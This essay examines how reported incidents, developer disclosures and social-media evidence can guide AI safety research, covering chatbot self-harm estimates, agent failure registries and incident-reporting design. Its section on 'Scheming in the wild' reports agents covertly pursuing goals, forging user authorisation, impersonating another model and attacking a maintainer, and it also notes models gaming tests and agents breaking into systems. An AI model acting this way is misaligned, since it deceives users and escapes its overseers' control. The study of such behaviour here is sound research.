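Press attention has a clearer effect on some of OpenAI's grants, since OpenAI made relevance to public discourse one of its criteria for funding research on AI and teenagers. But to show that reporting bias misdirected the money, we would also need evidence that OpenAI passed over a more common or more serious harm because the press covered it less.

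A researcher could test whether coverage affects what developers study by comparing similar incidents that received different amounts of coverage by chance, for example because one became public on the day of an election. If developers later did more research on the better-covered incidents, publicity would be the likely reason. The test would need many pairs of incidents and would still miss unpublished research.

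## How far can data reported by the developers be trusted?

Developers' own records could correct much of the bias in incident databases, because a company can count conversations that journalists never hear about. But outsiders can rarely check the records, and each company decides which figures to publish. These figures are good evidence that a problem exists and a rough guide to its size, but much weaker evidence that it is shrinking or that one company's models are safer than another's.

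### What developers can see, and why they may not share it

A company that runs a chatbot can usually see what users typed and what the model replied. It knows how many people used each model, which requests its filters blocked and which accounts it banned. A journalist may learn about one user who came to harm, but only the company can find out how many others had similar conversations.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, considered why so little of this information reaches the public. When he began work on the AIID in 2018, he expected companies and governments to add their own records to a shared system. Eight years later, they have not done so in the way he hoped.

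McGregor's main explanation is liability. A written record of incidents, like research into a product's dangers, could help people who sue the company. He pointed to a March 2026 verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a jury trial over social media addiction. Roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome.

Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues" instead of incident reports. These include user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model, and they can contain much of the same information without describing anything as a harm. So a company could truthfully say that it has recorded few incidents even if it holds thousands of complaints.

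McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This might make products safer, but it would not improve the public record. It could also leave safety researchers with too little to study, since a requirement that a chatbot mention a crisis hotline, for example, does not explain why an earlier conversation went wrong.

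He expects governments to find it easier to collect reports of security incidents than of other harms, because companies already accept that sharing security flaws benefits everyone. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and seek a path to federal reporting.

Companies also have reasons to publish. Good figures can reassure customers and regulators, and a company under criticism may want to show that it understands the problem. OpenAI published its best-known figure on users in distress two months after the Raine family sued, in a post that also described improvements to GPT-5.

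### The 0.15% figure

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people were in more than one group. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by that December, so 0.15% would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

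This estimate could not have come from an incident database. It measures exposure and doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some of these users would have had suicidal thoughts anyway.

The estimate is also fragile because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could have a large effect on the numbers, and that its estimates might "change materially". In this invented example, two very different situations lead to the same published figure:

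| | Detector that flags too many people | Detector that misses too many |
|---|---|---|
| Users checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Users who really show signs | 1,000 (0.10%) | 3,000 (0.30%) |
| Real cases found | 900 | 1,500 |
| Other users flagged by mistake | 600 | 0 |
| Total flagged | 1,500 (0.15%) | 1,500 (0.15%) |

The 600 mistakes are only 0.06% of the users who showed no signs, so even a very accurate detector could inflate the figure by half. OpenAI said it accepts some false alarms to find more real cases, but its post doesn't give the detector's error rates.

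The figure could also be too low. It covers explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hint at what they are planning. The counting software will miss more cases if it underestimates how serious some messages are, as OpenAI had admitted its blocking software did.

A single estimate can't show a trend, and OpenAI did not update it in its next detailed account of this work. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training ChatGPT to notice risks that build up gradually, partly with short notes about a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. An increase from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but in the first case the model would still fail most of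 the time.

### An estimate for all chatbots

Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% figure to estimate how often chatbots responded badly to people at risk in 2024 and in 2025. Their estimate covers conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

They started with incident databases. A language model searched the AIID and found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides. It found 12 for 2025:

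- six cases of individual suicide, self-harm or suicidal thinking
- three reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers
- three broad stories about many people or many chatbots

The language model also estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two of the broad stories: an assessment of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote suicide and other harms, and a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

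OpenAI's statement concerned people who raised the subject, whatever ChatGPT replied, so it should not be included in a count of bad answers. It also shows how disclosure can make a company look worse. OpenAI's disclosure helped raise the total from a handful of cases to more than 10,000. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, so there was no similar number to add.

The OECD's monitor had a similar problem. Its matching entries for the United States rose from 8 to 77, but most described lawsuits, broad trends or events already in the list. After removing the broad stories and duplicates, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

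Since the databases contained so few real cases, they estimated the totals from usage data:

1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that about 18% were in the United States.
2. They used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to estimate the users of all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
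3. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They multiplied the conversations by the share of poor responses in OpenAI's tests, using the results for whichever model was ChatGPT's default at the time.

The table shows how the last step works. The yearly totals come from the paper, but the split of 2025 into three periods is a rough reconstruction from the paper's user figures.

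| Period | Conversations | Share of poor responses | Poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

Poor responses rose about 1.7-fold while conversations tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. In the current version of the paper, the software assigns a probability of 58.6% to this "mitigating" pattern, 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". Even if "mitigating" is correct, 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

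### How much depends on OpenAI's grading

This improvement comes entirely from the scores OpenAI gave GPT-5. If the tests had shown no progress, the share of poor responses would have stayed at 60%, the total for 2025 would have been 7.2 million, and harm would have tripled along with use.

OpenAI used the same definitions to train and grade the model, but the clinicians it recruited provide a partly separate check. They also found an improvement, though a smaller one. By their count, the October model gave 52% fewer poor responses about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, whereas the percentages in the table imply a fall of 87%. Using the clinicians' figure for the last three months of 2025 would put the year's total at about 5 million and the share of poor responses at about 41%.

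The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably far too high. Mengesha and colleagues calculated them by applying error rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests to every relevant conversation, although OpenAI warned that those rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

Even so, the trend could be right if the tests exaggerate every model's failures by the same factor, but they may not. Suppose an old model failed 60% of the hardest conversations and 5% of ordinary ones, and a new model fails 8% and 4%. A test made up of hard cases would show a large improvement that most users would never notice.

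OpenAI estimated that unacceptable responses about suicide and self-harm in real use fell by 65% after the August version of GPT-5. This is some reassurance on this point, because it is close to the 60% fall in the table (from 20% to 8%). However, OpenAI used its own definitions for this estimate too.

The calculation also assumes that every other company's chatbot improved at the same pace as ChatGPT. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and its competitors still responded poorly 60% of the time, ChatGPT would have given about 2.7 million poor responses and the others 2.4 million. The overall share of poor responses would then have fallen to about 42% instead of 33%.

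The direction of the trend depends mostly on OpenAI's grading, while its size also depends on the other companies. The improvement could disappear if competitors started out much safer than ChatGPT and then became less safe, but there are no comparable figures to test this. Companion chatbots are a particular concern because they are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that any error from using OpenAI's figures for other companies grows as ChatGPT's share of users falls.

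An error in the 0.15% figure would not change the trend if the true share were the same in both years. If that share were 0.30%, for example, conversations and poor responses would double in both years. A change in the share between the two years would be more of a problem. One survey found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. If people also became more likely to discuss suicide with a chatbot, both exposure and total harm grew faster than estimated.

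Another reason the probabilities are less exact than they look is that the software varied harm and exposure independently, although the team had calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out, while an error in OpenAI's grading would affect only the harm.

### Why a company that looks harder can appear worse

Suppose criminals try to misuse one company's model 1,000 times in a year and another's 2,000 times. The first company detects 80% of the attempts and the second detects 10%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 800 cases and the second reports 200. The second company looks four times safer, although criminals tried to misuse its model twice as often.

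Better detection can raise a single company's count of misuse cases even as misuse falls, just as growing press attention can inflate the count in an incident database.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* when they tried to work out whether AI was becoming safer per use, using a measure for insurers comparable to road deaths per mile driven. They combined entries in the AIID, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents, then compared it with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and use by about 350%, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80%.

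The company disclosures included banned accounts, content OpenAI moderated, and reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US child-protection centre. Trout and colleagues warned that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. They also noted that these figures mix harms that happened with harms the company prevented. For example, an account that a company closes before anyone gets hurt adds to the index just as an injury does.

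When the researchers removed both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' figures, the ratio rose sharply instead of falling. They attributed this partly to missing data for 2023, but it also shows that the companies' disclosures support few conclusions by themselves. Anthropic, for example, sent no reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2023, perhaps because there was nothing to find or because the company had not yet built good detection tools.

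A single action can also account for most of a reported total. In 2024, OpenAI removed a feature that let people find shared ChatGPT conversations, and it recorded the removed links as moderation. They would have made up more than 80% of the moderation OpenAI carried out on its own initiative that year, so Trout and colleagues left them out. Any total of NCMEC reports across AI companies needs the same check, because one company's bulk search could produce most of the apparent trend.

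The paper's many contributors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks. They have an interest in AI appearing insurable, although they were open about the index's weaknesses.

Reports on criminal misuse have a similar limitation. Mengesha and colleagues cite data that Anthropic gave to Verizon on 793 people or groups who had broken its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical offender asked Claude for help with about 15 hacking techniques, and some with 40 or more. Outsiders could not have gathered this data, but it covers only the offenders Anthropic caught. Someone who returns for dozens of tasks gives the company more chances to notice, so those who escaped detection may well have asked for less.

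### What a registry of agent failures records

Outside researchers also affect which companies appear in the record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of failures and security flaws involving AI agents and similar systems. The researchers gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, merged the duplicates and required a supporting quotation for each record. They also separated harm to a real person or organisation from demonstrations that harm was possible.

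| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| The system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or company disclosed a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records exist because somebody looked for a weakness and published it. Kumar and colleagues wrote that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, while reports of safeguards that worked are rare. A developer that pays researchers to find flaws will tend to have more entries than one that ignores its flaws.

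A few prolific publishers can change the overall results. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action, 24% involved actual harm. One website accounted for 75 of the 336, and excluding it raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to rank companies or estimate how often agents fail. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they classified it.

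For a safety team, the registry is more useful as a source of test cases than as a ranking of risks. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether agents follow instructions hidden in the material they read. Every test involved an attacker, so none covered the 92 cases in which a system failed without an attacker. A gap like this matters regardless of how many similar failures went unreported.

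### Late disclosure

Companies also differ in how quickly they disclose incidents. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face intrusion ten days after its agents first broke in, while Anthropic's January incident became public only in August.

Delays like these make recent periods look safer than they were. To allow for this, Mengesha and colleagues' search software can wait three months after a period ends before counting its incidents. It would then count incidents from the first quarter of 2026 at the end of June, which is still too early to include Anthropic's January incident. In the meantime, the company that discloses faster would look worse.

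### Evidence from public posts

One way around the developers is to collect what users publish themselves. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for cases of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developer or user does not share. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four stages:

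1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the posts and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, which requires clear evidence that an ordinary mistake is the less plausible explanation.
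4. The team merged posts about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

In the case with the highest score, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the volunteer who maintained it rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another case, Claude wrote itself a message authorising it to publish a website, then claimed that the user had sent it. In a third, a user asked an agent to start another AI model. The agent failed to do so and pretended to be that model for seven hours.

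The AI Incident Database (AIID) had recorded only a small fraction of the incidents. Most caused little lasting damage and would not have interested journalists, but could be useful to safety researchers. Some resembled behaviour that researchers had previously reported mainly in experiments, where critics could argue that the artificial set-up had encouraged it.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing discussion of the subject does not easily explain the whole increase. The increase could still reflect wider use of agents. Several more capable models came out during those months, and so did OpenClaw, a popular open-source system for running agents. If use also grew by a factor of 4.9, the rate of scheming did not change. The posts contain no information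 about how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

The total also depends on the cut-off. About 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, and a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182. The team tested the scoring on 52 posts, and Claude agreed with the human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other. The test was small, and Claude was also judging some incidents that involved Claude.

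Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake and that X users are disproportionately technology professionals. Employees may be unable to post about failures at work, so many cases never become public. Deceptive agents are also hard to distinguish from incompetent ones. For example, a coding agent that destroyed the infrastructure holding two and a half years of students' work may simply have misunderstood its instructions.

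So this method can show that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory, even if no company agrees to disclose it. Researchers would still need the developers' internal monitoring data to find out how common the behaviour is. The outside checks also come from a small group of researchers. Mylius worked on both this study and Mengesha and colleagues' paper, and McGregor contributed to that paper and to the insurance study.

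### Letting outsiders see the records

Independent investigators can see evidence that public posts don't contain. METR and Redwood had such access at OpenAI, but only briefly and for an event that was already public. Outside requests can also reveal events that were not yet public, as METR's request to Anthropic did.

Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's claims about distressed users without reading anyone's conversations. They can write their own test conversations, ask independent clinicians to grade the answers, and apply the same test to every chatbot. *SAFE-Teen*, which used simulated conversations with teenagers, was a step in this direction. The results of such a test could replace the weakest assumption in the self-harm estimate, which is that all companies' models improved together.

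Checking the 0.15% figure would require access to real conversations. An auditor could find false alarms by reading a sample of the conversations OpenAI flagged, but would also need to look for cases the detector missed. If the detector missed 0.1% of the users it didn't flag, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would include only about ten missed cases. The auditor could save effort by concentrating on conversations the detector almost flagged.

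None of the tasks announced for OpenAI's embedded assessors in November covers this figure. The conversations are also among the most private that people have with a chatbot, so an audit would need strict limits on who could read them and what those readers could keep.

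## Should safety research follow reported incidents more closely?

Recorded harm is a fairly good guide to problems that are already common, but a poor guide to catastrophes that have never occurred. The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give incidents, since hardly anyone argues that developers should use only one kind of evidence.

### Arguments for following incidents

An incident proves that a failure can happen in real use, which a laboratory test often cannot do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written for governments, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also reports that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Developers need more evidence from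 outside their tests as those tests become less reliable.

Incidents can also correct wrong expectations. OpenAI had worried mainly about political disinformation before it found people using its models for medical spam. More research on disinformation would not have revealed the spam. A shared record of incidents lets companies learn from each other's failures, as McGregor argued.

A different argument is that a company may owe something to the people its product has already injured, even if research on another topic would prevent more harm in future. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, point out that public debate often sets distant catastrophes against present harms, and that for children the present harms are already prominent and measurable.

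### Arguments against

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that incident databases may capture the events that attract the most attention, rather than the most probable or severe ones. They compare the record to past performance in financial markets, which may be a poor predictor of future returns.

The problem is worst for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of ten years without one is about 90%, so we should expect a clean record even though the danger is real. Ten years without a catastrophe would not even rule out an annual chance of 25% by the usual 5% statistical standard, because the chance of a clean record would still be about 6%. AI systems also change so quickly that we would learn little about current models from the earliest of those years.

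Research that follows an incident comes too late to protect the people harmed in it. This may be tolerable when a company can reverse the harm, but not when the harm is an engineered pandemic. Developers already act on this reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

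Following incidents can also lead to narrow repairs, a problem for the product teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed. A team could patch many faults without ever studying their shared cause. But this problem comes from how companies use incidents, and they can avoid it. After the 2026 agent intrusions, Anthropic kept investigating even though it could already have blamed a configuration error.

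Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. Their report makes no policy recommendations and addresses governments rather than research managers.

The dilemma is less severe for research than for law. A developer that studies a danger that never appears loses money and researchers' time, but it can stop the project, whereas a bad law is harder to undo. This is a good reason to begin research on a severe risk well before the evidence would justify regulating it.

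### A rule for comparing topics

A simple rule helps to show where incidents should count:

**value of a topic = expected harm × share of the harm that research could prevent × chance that nobody else will do the work**

Charitable funders often use a similar test, which they call importance, tractability and neglectedness. Incident records mainly help developers judge importance, and even then developers need to account for harms that are filtered out of the databases. For harms without a record, developers have to rely on models, laboratory studies and theory.

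In this invented example, a developer can afford one of three projects, which all cost the same. Harm means the number of people seriously hurt over the next five years.

| | Fake nude images of pupils | Emotional dependence on chatbots | AI-assisted attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 300 | 60 | 0 |
| Expected harm | 10,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 (a 1% chance of 500,000) |
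| Share research could prevent | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Chance nobody else will do it | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| People spared | 20 | 100 | 80 |

Fake images are the most reported harm and the largest expected harm, but the worst research topic of the three. Pupils can make the images with existing tools whose makers have no interest in the developer's findings, and other groups are already working on detection. The victims matter just as much, but a law against the tools might protect far more of them than a research project would.

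Suppose journalists missed two-thirds of the image cases, so the true figure is 30,000. The value of that topic triples to 60, but it still comes last. If the chance of a grid attack is 2% instead of 1%, however, the value of that topic doubles to 160 and it comes first. Incident data can't show whether the chance of something that has never happened is 1% or 2%. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that risk analysts may need expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates, but add that its limits for advanced AI are underexplored.

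An incident can affect the other factors too. It may make research more likely to succeed, as Delaney and colleagues argued. Publicity may also attract other researchers, which makes the topic less neglected. Strauss and colleagues found a gap in research on chatbot addiction, which suggests that this doesn't always happen quickly.

The rule leaves out any duty a company has to people it has already harmed. It also assumes that someone will use the results. If a developer would never accept losing revenue by making its chatbot less engaging, the 5% in the middle column should be much lower.

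### A study of incidents involving children

Many reported harms may not call for research on models. Jiao and colleagues examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which a person under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

After a pilot round, two members of the team independently classified the incidents and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident, they recorded the harm to individual children, the wider harm to society, and the one failure most directly involved in the harm.

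| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Largest group within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 59% | Use that violated the norms of its setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, about a third of the total. Jiao and colleagues caution that this ranking reflects what gets reported, so it probably understates slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot.

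To test the classifications, the team compared the two members' independent answers on 150 randomly chosen incidents. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.73 for the type of harm, 0.67 for the type of failure and 0.58 for whether to flag a plausible worst case. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones from 0.67, so Jiao and colleagues call all their findings about failures provisional.

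Recording only the failure closest to the harm also understates the role of models, because the school that installs a model or the person who misuses it comes later in the chain of causes. If someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate, the study records only malicious use, even though the generator contributed by producing the picture. Model behaviour may therefore have played some part in many more than 15% of the incidents.

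Counting 146 cases of overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design as deployment failures is also debatable, because a chatbot's warmth may come from the product's design, the model's training or both. Moving all 146 to model behaviour would raise that category's share to 26% and reduce deployment and governance to 48%, which would still be the largest group. The main finding therefore holds under this change, though it is still a finding about reported incidents.

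The paper's data do not fully support its title. Jiao and colleagues argue that a system can pass every safety benchmark and still harm children. This is plausible, but they did not compare the incidents with the test scores of the systems involved.

### When to change a product or a rule instead

Three cases from the study need different responses. In 2023, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so age checks or warnings for users could not have protected them. Jiao and colleagues recommend limiting what such tools will generate and requiring proof that the person depicted has consented. The app's makers profit from it and would probably comply only if the law required them to.

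In 2025, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a pupil's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. Research might reduce the error rate, but some errors will remain. The school could have required a person to confirm the alert before armed police responded. This change is cheap and doesn't require understanding the detector's internal workings.

In the third case, a 14-year-old died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. This case leaves more to research. Every reply in a conversation can look acceptable while the relationship as a whole becomes harmful, so a test that grades single replies will miss the problem. Jiao and colleagues call for evaluating the safety of whole sessions. Researchers would first have to find out which patterns over weeks or months predict harm, and which interventions help without abruptly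 cutting off a distressed user.

A developer can sort most incidents by asking whether anyone already knows how to prevent a repeat. If someone does and the developer controls the remedy, the developer should change the product. If someone else controls the remedy and has little reason to use it, a rule is more likely to work. Research is most useful when nobody knows what would work, or when the known remedies would also cause serious harm.

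Some incidents call for enforcing existing rules rather than doing new research. The study attributed 227 incidents mainly to breaches of rules or poor governance. New research on speech models would not have helped, for example, the families whose children's voice recordings Amazon kept after parents had asked it to delete them. The study cites this case, which led to action by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023, as a breach of rules.

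### Near misses and confidential reports

Other industries learn from failures that hurt nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites one hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. AI developers could also learn from near misses before anyone is injured.

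The paper uses a review of earlier literature to identify seven choices in designing a reporting system. It then discusses when each option is suitable, drawing on nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column of the table lists the options that would probably help safety researchers most.

| Choice | Options | Probably best for research |
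|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, outsiders, governments | Staff and users, to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | All three, with tighter limits on sharing security flaws |
| Stage of the risk | Hazard, hazard exposed to the outside world, near miss, harm | Near misses and harm |
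| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for near misses, mandatory for severe harm |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential, so that investigators can ask questions |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing with researchers |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. An engineer is unlikely to voluntarily report a mistake to an agency that can fine her employer, so systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare. A government that wants both may have to build two systems.

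Aviation has the best-known system for learning from safety incidents. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected more than 2 million confidential reports since 1975. It removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. A similar reporting system for AI might have picked up the warning signs that some OpenAI staff noticed weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

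But aviation's voluntary scheme does not transfer easily to other industries. US railways copied it, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details that investigators would need. Aviation's regulator also runs some of its other voluntary schemes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

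The paper does not analyse costs and benefits, but a rough calculation suggests that reviewing near misses could require a lot of staff. If a developer had 100 harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each, it would have 30,000 reports to review. At half an hour each, this would take 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time staff. Software could do some of the sorting, and a clear threshold would exclude ordinary product complaints.

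In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Giving AI companies the same protection, however, could deprive a bereaved family of evidence. A law could protect the report itself but leave the underlying chat records available to the court.

Near-miss reporting would reduce the bias towards dramatic harm, but developers with good monitoring would still report more than careless ones. Studying near misses also helps prevent a catastrophe only if the two have similar causes. Researchers may learn little about the design of a biological weapon, for example, from a thousand reports of agents deleting the wrong file.

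Voluntary systems also depend on who feels safe enough to report. The longer version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that a lack of confidentiality can change both how many incidents people report and which kinds. Full anonymity may reassure people, but it makes false or incomplete reports harder to check.

Mandatory reporting depends less on companies' goodwill, but companies can exploit gaps in the definitions. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts of encrypted data even when the encryption key was stolen too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

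Jiao and colleagues propose adding details about children to existing reporting systems, such as the child's age band and whether the child used the system or only appeared in its output. This would take little extra work where companies already have to file reports. It would make children's cases easier to find but would not reveal incidents below the reporting threshold.

### Researchers' access to usage data

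Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often people used a system safely. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information about AI in real use: where organisations deploy models, how people use the resulting products, and what effects follow, including harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised statistics on use, but companies disclose little overall. Outsiders often have to reconstruct the rest from surveys and voluntary reports.

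Developers could let approved researchers analyse conversations on a secure system without removing copies. Researchers could then compare users who came to harm with similar users who did not, a comparison that news reports and company totals don't allow. They could also look for harms that no journalist has reported.

The main drawback is the risk to users' privacy. Even with names removed, a conversation about a rare illness in a small town could identify the user. Companies would also have to pay for the secure system, vet the researchers and accept that some findings will embarrass them. Researchers would need the right to publish without the company's approval for their findings to be credible.

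Usage data would correct much of the bias caused by press attention, but it would cover only the companies that took part. It would leave out models that people run on their own computers and victims who never used the product, such as the girls in Almendralejo. Chat records also cover only the conversation, so researchers would still need interviews or health records to learn what happened afterward.

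### Dividing the research budget

Better data would still leave out harms that have not happened. Developers could reserve part of their research budgets to study them. Neither Bengio and colleagues nor Ziosi and colleagues propose a particular share, and the right share would depend on how much work other organisations were doing.

The rule for comparing topics is one reason to divide the money between them. In the earlier example, the first project on emotional dependence would spare 100 people, and the first on power grids would spare 80. A second project on dependence would probably achieve less than the first, because researchers tend to start with the most promising ideas. If the second project would spare only 50 people, the developer should spend its second grant on power grids, even though that topic came second in the table.

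Setting aside resources for dangers nobody has yet described is harder to justify with numbers, because researchers can't estimate the expected harm. A programme like OpenAI's earlier workstream on "unknown unknowns" could search for unfamiliar behaviour in new models, ask outsiders to attack a system without telling them what to look for, and study incidents that fit no existing category.

If a company reserved 10% of a $50 million safety research budget for risks with no reported incidents, it would have $5 million less for research that could help people who are suffering now, and it might never learn whether the reserved money prevented anything. The choice of topics would also reflect the biases of researchers instead of those of journalists, since researchers may prefer dangers that are intellectually interesting or that their colleagues already worry about. Giving some of the money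 to outside groups with different views would reduce this bias, though the company would still choose the groups.

At the largest developers, research on everyday harm may need protected funding more than research on catastrophes does. Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do, such as helping to make weapons, and pay less systematic attention to how people deploy them. A developer with such a framework already has a process for funding work on catastrophes. It could set aside a second portion of its research funding for harms that are happening now, and use incident records, corrected for exposure and reporting bias, to choose topics within that portion.
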